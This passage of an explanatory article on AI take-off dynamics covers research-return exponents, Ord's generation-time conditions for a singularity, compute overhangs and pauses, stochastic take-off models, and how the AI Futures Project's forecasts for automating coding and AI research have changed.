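
| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens after full automation |
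|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research workforce | An explosion, as in the standard model |
| Slower than the workforce but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

Artificial researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and copies can share code and records of experiments. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Later training could make the copies more varied.

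Hardly anyone has tried to measure this ceiling. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs such a test, a high historical r is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks, because it comes from a period when there were too few researchers for the ceiling to matter much.

### Data and training time

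Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that this supply is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed. The same method should help in AI research, where results are also quick to check. A shortage of data may therefore do more to confine an explosion to such fields than to prevent one.

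Ho and Whitfill are less sure. Much of the historical progress that looks like better software may have come from better data. If most of it did, they would consider an explosion less likely, although AI can also improve data by filtering it and checking it for errors.

Training time causes a different problem. In the example with a tenfold speed-up, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If every doubling required a new training run, the schedule would become impossible after about eight months. Developers could avoid this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by getting more than one doubling from each run. AI might also make training faster. Eth and Davidson considered a series of models in which each one slightly shortens the training of the next, so new generations arrive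 at ever shorter intervals. But training will always take some time, so the intervals would eventually have to stop shrinking.

### A mathematical singularity needs ever shorter generations

Ord worked out what happens when the intervals stop shrinking. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if any gain in software immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

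Suppose software quality starts at 1, and each three-month round of improvement adds the square of the current value. Quality rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after 15 months, 3,263,442. Under the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time in three-month units, it reaches infinity after three months. Growth in rounds is faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have finished by then and each added a finite amount.

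Ord proved that software quality which improves in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord named it after the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains must eventually take software quality past every finite level.

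Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, as the following cases show.

| Length of round *n* | Gain in round *n* | Mathematical singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Any finite amount | No |
| 1/n | Quality *A* is multiplied by 2^A | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | 1/n | Yes |
| 1/2^n | 1 | Yes |

Rounds of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would take forever to complete, however much each one achieved, because their sum grows without limit. Yudkowsky's series of two years, one year, six months and so on meets the Zeno condition because it adds up to four years, but only if the rounds keep halving forever.

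Ord thinks something would almost certainly stop rounds of improvement from getting ever shorter. Some rounds take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the instructions and tools it works with. But such changes affect a small part of what makes AI good at research, and their benefits would probably run out quickly unless the underlying model improved too. Better methods for training a model take months to put into practice, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times, but each probably has a minimum.

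This makes a mathematical singularity much less likely than the standard equation suggests, but progress can still be fast. It also makes the outcome hard to predict from measurements. In the fifth round of the three-month example, software quality doubles about every eight days. Someone who tracked only the doubling time would see it fall towards zero and might expect a singularity, even though every round still takes three months. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. He also points out that a period of acceleration, even a self-sustaining one, doesn't show that growth will reach infinity, because that depends on all future rounds.

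Even an infinite METR time horizon might mean little. An AI would have one if it never failed at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

### The phases of an explosion

If generation times have a minimum and each round improves software by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through the following phases:

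| Phase | What happens | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential |
| 1 | AI does more and more of it, and rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | AI does all of it, and rounds are as short as they can be | Exponential, but much steeper |
| 3 | Software approaches a limit | Levels off |

Acceleration begins at full automation in the example from Chan and colleagues, but in Ord's phases most of it comes earlier, while AI is still taking over the work. If Ord is right, someone who counted forward from full automation would start when the explosion was already well under way. But growth in phase 2 would also be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

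The height of the final plateau depends on what limits the software. The best possible program for today's chips might still be far below what physics allows, and a neural network might not be the best possible design. In Forethought's report on the speed of an explosion, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that after full automation, efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. If phase 2 ran at ten times that pace, it would reach those limits in about 7 to 19 months.

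### What general AI would guarantee

General AI that matched the best researchers and cost little to run would supply research labour without any hiring. This would make *E* grow with *A*, as the equation requires, but it would not determine r, provide more chips for experiments or remove the minimum generation time. General AI that only matched an average person might not be able to do the research.

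Still, progress can speed up dramatically even if r does not exceed 1. As Ho and Whitfill note, r mainly determines what happens in the long run. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is 0.8 and growth eventually fades. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 15 percent longer than the one before, and nine doublings take a little over six years. Now suppose that automation also makes the effective research workforce ten times as large at the outset. Progress then starts 6.3 times as fast, and the nine doublings take only 12 months, compared with 17 months in the example with r = 1.39, which did not include such a jump. At today's steady pace, they would take more than three years.

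A fading burst could therefore compress years of progress into months, and might cause a technological singularity if it lasted long enough. Ord similarly points out that if AI research ran ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, even with no further acceleration.

The size of the initial jump matters as much as r, and it is just as uncertain. A single company might run millions of artificial researchers, but a shortage of chips for experiments or a low limit on parallel work could leave most of them with little to do. Cheap, expert-level general AI would very probably speed up AI research, but it is still unclear whether the speedup would be enough for an intelligence explosion. A forecast that starts from the arrival of general AI therefore needs to estimate both the probability that an explosion follows and how long it would take.

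## How a delay in general AI moves the date

If general AI does trigger an intelligence explosion, the date of the singularity is the date of the trigger plus the length of take-off. Suppose general AI arrives later than a forecaster expected by a delay Δ, and take-off then lasts τ₁ instead of the expected τ₀. The predicted date moves by

Δ − (τ₀ − τ₁)

The part in brackets is the time that a faster take-off saves. It can't exceed τ₀, so the date moves by at least Δ − τ₀. For a forecaster who expects a two-year take-off, a ten-year delay postpones the singularity by at least eight years, and a thirty-year delay by at least 28. Long delays therefore postpone the singularity by nearly their full length or more. The shift has no matching upper limit, because whatever held up general AI may also lengthen take-off.

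This arithmetic doesn't apply to a pure trend forecast, which leaves general AI out, or to gradual automation, which has no single date to delay. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats automation as a rising share of AI research. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, it projects 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, even without full automation. In that model, 99 percent automation comes later mainly if software gets harder to improve or if automation spreads more slowly.

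Slower automation delays later milestones more than earlier ones. If AI's share of the work rises by 4 percentage points a year instead of 5, it reaches 50 percent two and a half years later (after 12.5 years instead of 10) and 99 percent about five years later (after nearly 25 years instead of nearly 20).

### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. It uses the equation for fully automated research, with the exponents from the earlier example in which progress became ten times as fast after 17 months:

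dA/dt = k × C^1.4 × A^1.39

Here *A* is software quality, *C* is computing power and *k* is a constant. If *C* stays constant, *A* reaches infinity 19 months after the trigger. That infinity is only a marker for the end of take-off.

Now let computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, both before and after the trigger, and assume that software is equally good whenever general AI arrives. With the delay Δ in months, take-off lasts

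τ = ln(1 + 19g × e^(−gΔ)) / g

months, where *g* is about 0.107, the monthly growth rate of C^1.4. The last column of the table assumes that take-off can't be shorter than six months.

| General AI arrives | Length of take-off | Date moves by | Date moves by, with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.4 months | – | – |
| 1 year later | 4.2 months | 5.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 3 years later | 0.4 months | 26 months | 32 months |
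| 5 years later | 1 day | 4.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 years later | 2 minutes | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

A one-year delay in general AI postpones the singularity by less than six months, because general AI then has 2.5 times as much computing power, which shortens take-off. At first, each month of delay postpones the singularity by only about ten days. But take-off soon becomes so short that more computing power can't shorten it much further, and from then on each month of delay postpones the singularity by nearly a month.

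A two-minute take-off is implausible. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues, each round of improvement probably takes some minimum time. Six months is an arbitrary choice for that minimum, but with any minimum, a delay in general AI postpones the singularity by more than it would without one.

The exponents are also doubtful, which matters for the effect of a short delay but not of a long one. If both estimates behind them were half as large, and the first doubling of software quality still took 4.5 months at constant computing power, a take-off beginning now would last 20 months. A three-year delay would then move the date by 21 months, and a ten-year delay by 8.3 years.

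### When the missing piece is an idea

The example assumes that chips accumulate while people wait for general AI. This creates a compute overhang, which is computing power built up before the software that can use it exists. At 2.5-fold growth a year, computing power would be 16 times as large after three years and about 9,500 times as large after ten. After a ten-year delay, a system that would originally have needed all of a company's computers could run as thousands of copies on its first day.

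Shulman and Sandberg reached this possibility in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) by questioning a common argument about when general AI will arrive. It held that computers would cheaply exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, that the software would follow within about two more, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. They doubted that software would follow so reliably. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg points out that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Some discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten years.

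Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would be slower than a late one. If the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as a large project can afford the hardware. It will need nearly all of that hardware, so at first the explosion can go only as fast as chips improve. If the software is hard to develop, human-level AI will arrive when hardware is already plentiful, and the explosion will be sudden. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

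The roboticist Hans Moravec took the hardware side of this dispute, arguing in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster machines. He estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected a computer that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

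That date had moved a long way. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he had thought a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was thinking of a supercomputer in about 20 years, and by the mid-1980s of a $10,000 machine in 2020 or 2030. He had raised his estimate of the necessary power a hundredfold, and was waiting for a cheap machine instead of expecting someone to pay for a giant one.

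John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI research, believed that the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough for general AI. He joked that the field lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, a hardware overhang has been growing for half a century. On Moravec's view there should be almost no overhang, because AI arrives at about the same time as the hardware it needs.

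### Would the chips really pile up?

Most of the argument about overhangs concerns policy. Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they think hardware would keep improving and progress would leap ahead when the pause ended. The 2023 LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* replies that a pause would also reduce demand for chips, which would lower investment in chip factories and research and bring fewer people into the field. It also argues that AI companies would need time to use up any remaining overhang, because many of the steps depend on earlier ones.

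One commenter calculated that after a three-year pause, a training run could be 32,000 times as large in effective terms. The figure multiplies a 64-fold gain from hardware, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. It assumes three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, which is much faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the worked example. The commenter's stronger point was that makers of video games and users of existing AI would keep buying chips. A pause that covered only the largest training runs might therefore leave most of the demand for chips in place.

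The policy writer Anton Leicht counted today's "minimal compute overhang" among the reasons not to pause AI. A response, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, questions whether the overhang matters, arguing that any speed-up from spare chips would be tiny compared with the speed-up from taking people out of AI research. That may be true of the explosion as a whole, but a forecast of how a delay changes take-off still has to account for the chips, since the research is automated with or without a delay. Leicht answered that a pause would hurt the companies financing the data centres and put some of the chips to other uses.

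The companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes the other half of Sandberg's conclusion, that an early explosion would be gentle. Its page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* argues that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms efficient enough to run a thousand smarter successors on the same machines. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb, so there seems to be plenty of room for such gains. If so, take-off could be short even if general AI arrived promptly, and a delay would shorten it by less.

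PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* summarizes a search through earlier technologies that found no clear case of an overhang, so history offers little guidance. A reader of AI Impacts' blog suggested that AI could be different because most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is building frontier systems. That would explain why a pause could create an overhang, but not why one should form without a pause, because if AI lacks computing power, companies will use it as it becomes available.

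### Slow hardware and deliberate restraint

If slow hardware progress delays general AI, no stockpile of hardware builds up, and the date can move by more than the delay. Suppose that in the worked example computing power reaches the necessary level three years late and then grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Take-off then lasts 13 months instead of 10.4, so the singularity comes 39 months later than predicted. If computing power stops growing once general AI arrives, take-off lasts 19 months and the singularity comes 45 months late.

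Hardware growth may well slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy chips in about six months, but needs two to three years to build a very large data centre and four to five to build a new cutting-edge chip factory. Slower hardware growth might also hold back software. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), investment in computing power also produces better algorithms, so cutting that investment slows algorithmic progress.

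The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts two milestones that can represent the start and end of take-off: the Automated Coder, and superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In one run of the model, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. When growth in computing power stopped at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrived in 2039 and superintelligence more than five years after that. Stopping this growth thus delayed the Automated Coder by nine years and superintelligence by more than twelve.

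Late general AI can mean slow take-off even without a halt in chip production. In other runs, gains in coding ability became harder to achieve, which delayed the Automated Coder and lengthened take-off from 2.7 years to more than four, probably because computing power was growing more slowly by then. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* reports similar behaviour in Davidson's earlier model. Davidson's central estimate was that training general AI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. Lowering that to about 10³¹ made take-off, defined there as the rise from 20 to 100 percent automation of cognitive work, much faster. So if general AI is late because it needs more computing power than people thought, rather than because someone has yet to find the right idea, companies need the extra chips just to build the system, and Sandberg's rule that late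 means sudden no longer holds.

Deliberate restraint can have either effect, depending on what people limit. Limiting the training of large models but not chips resembles a missing idea, and the overhang grows while the limit lasts. A limit on chips resembles slow hardware. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates the effect of limiting chips, using a modified version of the AI Futures Model. It compares a company whose computing power stops growing at some point during take-off with one that also loses nine tenths of it. The second company takes about six times as long to get from one level of ability to another, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

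The slowdown is less than tenfold because a company with a tenth of the chips still makes more than a tenth of the software progress, and better software partly makes up for the missing hardware. The slowdown is still large because the company needs more software improvements to reach the same ability, and each is harder to find than the last. On these figures, a take-off that would have lasted one year with constant computing power lasts about six. Restraint that delays general AI by five years and also removes most of the chips would then postpone the singularity by ten years, whereas a five-year ban on large training runs might postpone it by little more than four.

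### Can 2045 survive if 2029 does not?

Kurzweil predicts general AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. He based both dates on the growth of computing power, so in his calculation the date of the singularity does not depend on when general AI arrives. But a forecaster who treats general AI as the trigger has to explain why the singularity would take sixteen years to follow. If the take-off were as short as in the worked example, general AI in 2029 would lead to the singularity by 2030.

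| General AI arrives | If take-off always lasts 16 years | If take-off lasts until hardware reaches its expected 2045 level | If general AI isn't needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 2034 | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 2049 | 2065 | 2049 or soon after | 2045 |

If general AI arrives five years late, the singularity can still happen in 2045 only if take-off shortens from sixteen years to eleven. That is possible if hardware determines when the singularity happens, and if hardware improves on schedule without help from general AI. The equation in the worked example gives this result when its constant is set so that take-off lasts sixteen years. Computing power would grow about two-millionfold in that time, so the early years of take-off would contribute almost nothing, and losing five of them would hardly matter. But if the sixteen years are for work that only general AI can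 begin, such as designing robots and having them build factories, the date moves to 2050.

If general AI slips by twenty years, it arrives in 2049, four years after the predicted singularity, so even an immediate take-off would be too late. To keep the 2045 date, the forecaster has to drop the assumption that general AI is necessary, for instance by arguing that AI could start the explosion by automating its own research while still being poor at other work. Kurzweil could also keep 2045 as the year computing power passes his chosen level, though it would be odd to call that a singularity if machines still couldn't do what people do.

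All three columns assume that hardware stays on schedule. Suppose its growth slows from 2026 onward, so that the computing power expected in 2029 arrives in 2034. Three years of expected growth would then take eight. At that pace, the level expected in 2045 would arrive around 2077, so the slowdown would delay general AI by five years and the singularity by 32. Any revision of Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on why general AI is late as well as how late it is.

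### A distribution instead of a date

So far, each take-off has had one definite length. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds chance to the equation. In its model, software improves in steps that arrive at random times. Each step multiplies software quality by the same factor, and better software makes the next step likely to come sooner. The paper uses the same exponents as the worked example, keeps computing power constant, and calculates how long the process takes to reach infinity.

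| Each improvement raises software quality by | Average take-off | 90 percent range | Chance that it ends within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
| 100 percent (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
| 900 percent (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

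If progress comes from many small improvements, the waits for them average out, so the date is nearly certain. If it depends on a few large improvements, a single lucky or unlucky wait can move the date by months. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, and Li and colleagues call the numbers illustrations. Whether an explosion happens in this model still depends only on whether the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1, and not on chance.

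As the end approaches, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same relative to the time left, because each improvement speeds up the process without otherwise changing it. If improvements are doublings, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90 percent range always runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 10 to 32 months when the doubling time is 4.5 months, and two to seven months when it has fallen to one month.

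A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins when AI has fully automated research, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would have to start before then.

This all assumes that the government knows the growth exponent, ε = λ − β, which is 0.39 in the example. In practice it is very uncertain, and Li and colleagues proved that this uncertainty makes the average wait infinite, even assuming an explosion will happen. When ε is small, halving it doubles the wait. If all values near zero are about equally likely, values between 0.05 and 0.1 therefore add about as much to the average as values between 0.1 and 0.2, and so do values between 0.025 and 0.05. These equal contributions continue without end, so their sum is infinite.

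Most waits can be short even when the average wait is infinite. Li and colleagues tried a range of values for r that matched one published estimate and gave a 74 percent chance that r exceeds 1. When r did exceed 1, the median wait was 17 months, though 15 percent of waits lasted more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. A forecaster should add the median wait to the date of the trigger, because adding an infinite mean doesn't give a date.

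The infinite mean also depends on computing power staying constant. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as in the worked example, halving ε lengthens take-off by at most about six and a half months instead of doubling it, so the mean is finite. Hardware growth shortens take-off after a delay, and it would also remove most of the very long waits.

### Slow deployment and diverted effort

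New software can't help with research until someone has trained and deployed it. Li and colleagues added a fixed deployment time to the equation and found that software quality then never reaches infinity at a finite date, however high r is. This agrees with Ord's result for rounds of fixed length. Growth still accelerates, and with a deployment time of three months, the total number of doublings since the start eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A singularity defined as reaching some high but finite level of ability would still happen, but somewhat later than the original equation implies.

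People could also slow take-off by diverting artificial researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety research. If they always diverted half of them, take-off in the example would last 2.6 times as long, about 50 months instead of 19. To prevent the explosion altogether, they would have to divert a rising share. Holding growth to an exponential rate would require diverting 47 percent when software was ten times as good as at the start, and 85 percent when it was a thousand times as good. Li and colleagues warn that even this wouldn't guarantee that safety research kept up.

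### Noticing the acceleration

A forecaster who missed the trigger might try to recognize take-off from the data. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would need to see to decide, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, whether progress was accelerating or merely exponential.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until then | Average time left |
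|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| A doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

Small improvements are each less informative, but they give earlier warning because there are so many of them. The evidence grows with roughly the cube of their number, because later waits between improvements differ more from what steady growth would produce. When improvements are small, making each one eight times smaller means the observer needs only about four times as many observations to reach a decision. If progress comes in doublings, however, research is already more than ten times as fast as at the start by the time the observer decides.

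These are the best possible results, and they assume very favourable conditions. The observer sees every improvement, knows how often improvements came before the acceleration, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it were real. Actual observers see papers and product releases and have to guess which matter. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 59 percent more improvements. For doublings, this raises the number needed from 9 to about 14, and by then, on average, less than two weeks of the take-off would remain.

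## How forecasts of the trigger have moved

A forecaster needs an expected date for the trigger to work out how a delay would move the singularity. The AI Futures Project has published such dates at least five times since April 2025 and explained most of the changes. Its main forecasters are its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Eli Lifland. The table gives their median dates for the Automated Coder, the group's milestone for coding automation.

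| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians shifted earlier by about two years in eight months. During 2025, the dates from the group's model had shifted later by three to five years, and in November 2026 its forecasters moved their dates earlier again.

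### AI 2027 and the correction that followed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows about a year later. The title gave the group's single most likely year, as they explained in a note added that November, but many readers took it as their central forecast. Their medians were later. A median can fall well after the most likely year because the trigger can't come much sooner than that year but could come decades after it.

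Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The story kept its date partly because moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. His median for AI that outdoes people at everything was around 2031 at the time.

Lifland and his colleagues made the forecast behind the story by extrapolating the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. They guessed how long that horizon would have to be before AI could do all of a company's coding, then allowed for AI speeding up its own development. With central values for every input, their model gave January 2027 if the horizon's doubling time kept shrinking and September 2028 if it stayed fixed. These dates were for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding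 milestone than the Automated Coder.

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 with one that has three stages:

- **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder. People still decide which experiments to run.
- **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete.
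- **The intelligence explosion.** AI does all the research, and progress continues until it approaches the limits of intelligence. With central values, better taste alone does not sustain acceleration, because each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations the doublings get faster.

With central values, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years after the earlier of the old model's two dates. The group broke the difference down roughly as follows:

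| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item came largely from correcting mistakes. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though discoveries get harder to make. The model also overstated AI's contribution in the years before full coding automation, partly because of a bug.

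Most of the five-year shift therefore came from better reasoning, and only a small part from slower progress than expected. The old model's range of dates could not have allowed for this, because the model itself was wrong. Lifland seems to have learned from this, since he added about a year and a half to the new model's date, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages.

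### Why the shape of the trend matters so much

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that one of the new model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. If doublings get easier, growth is hyperbolic, which the AI Futures Project calls "superexponential".

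A simplified example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose AI can reliably do tasks that take a person two hours, and an Automated Coder has to do tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to double ten times. The table assumes the first doubling takes five months.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
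| 10 percent longer than the last | 17 months | 80 months | 159 months |
| As long as the last | 15 months | 50 months | 75 months |
| 10 percent less than the last | 14 months | 33 months | 40 months |
| 20 percent less than the last | 12 months | 22 months | 24 months |

After three doublings the four curves are less than five months apart, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten they are nearly five years apart. So a forecaster can have good data on the past and still not know which curve applies.

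The required horizon is another guess. Fifteen doublings would correspond to tasks that take 32 working years instead of one. That stricter requirement adds 25 months if the doubling time stays fixed, but less than two months if it shrinks by 20 percent with each doubling. The AI Futures Project's model also measures progress in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Converting a doubling into months therefore requires another forecast, of how fast effective compute will grow.

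Lifland's main argument for hyperbolic growth in AI's time horizon, as he told AXRP, is that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks a system that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may take many. In the 2025 model he gave exponential and hyperbolic growth 45 percent each, and he later raised the hyperbolic share to 90 percent.

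This is a good argument about where the curve ends up, but the date depends on when the curve starts to bend, and the horizon could double steadily for years first. When Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential trend in December 2025, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the most recent models' faster doubling time of about four months, even the exponential trend reached it in 2030. He suspected that this pace was temporary, because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024 and could not keep expanding it at that rate once it used most of their training compute.

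Kwa considered the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the question, and built an eight-parameter model that doesn't use it. In the model, the share of AI research that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching but never reaching 100 percent. Its median date for 99 percent automation is 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

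The simpler model is easier to check, but its date also depends on the choice of threshold. On this kind of S-curve, going from 90 to 99 percent takes slightly more progress than going from 50 to 90 percent. The step from 90 to 99 percent would take nearly three years with a middle value for the speed of automation and the growth rates assumed for early 2026. No one can test the model against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025, and Kwa called the inputs "basically educated guesses".

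### Two years earlier in eight months

Another way to forecast is to compare events with a detailed prediction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the take-off the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75 percent.

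The same trend in coding ability prompted AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. METR had revised its time horizon measure, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He based the change on his judgement of what the measurements meant rather than on a new measurement, though he may well have been right.

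By August the group wanted a measure with a clearer endpoint. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) chose coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simple version of their method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder was May 2028.

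Estimates of current uplift differed widely. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees had put it at 4 on average. Yet if Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027, only 20 months earlier. The doubling time matters more, since changing it from five months to ten would move the date to early 2030.

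The full model combined uplift with time horizons and company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would count for more if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters also disagreed with one another, even though they used the same model:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
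|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as technically possible. The forecasters differ most about the late end, which a median of January 2030 doesn't show. Lifland gives a one-in-ten chance that coding automation takes more than 44 years.

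### The November revision

The largest change came after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

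The group concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

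Several simple extrapolations support these dates. Extending the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated puts it in late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of uplift puts it in mid-2028.

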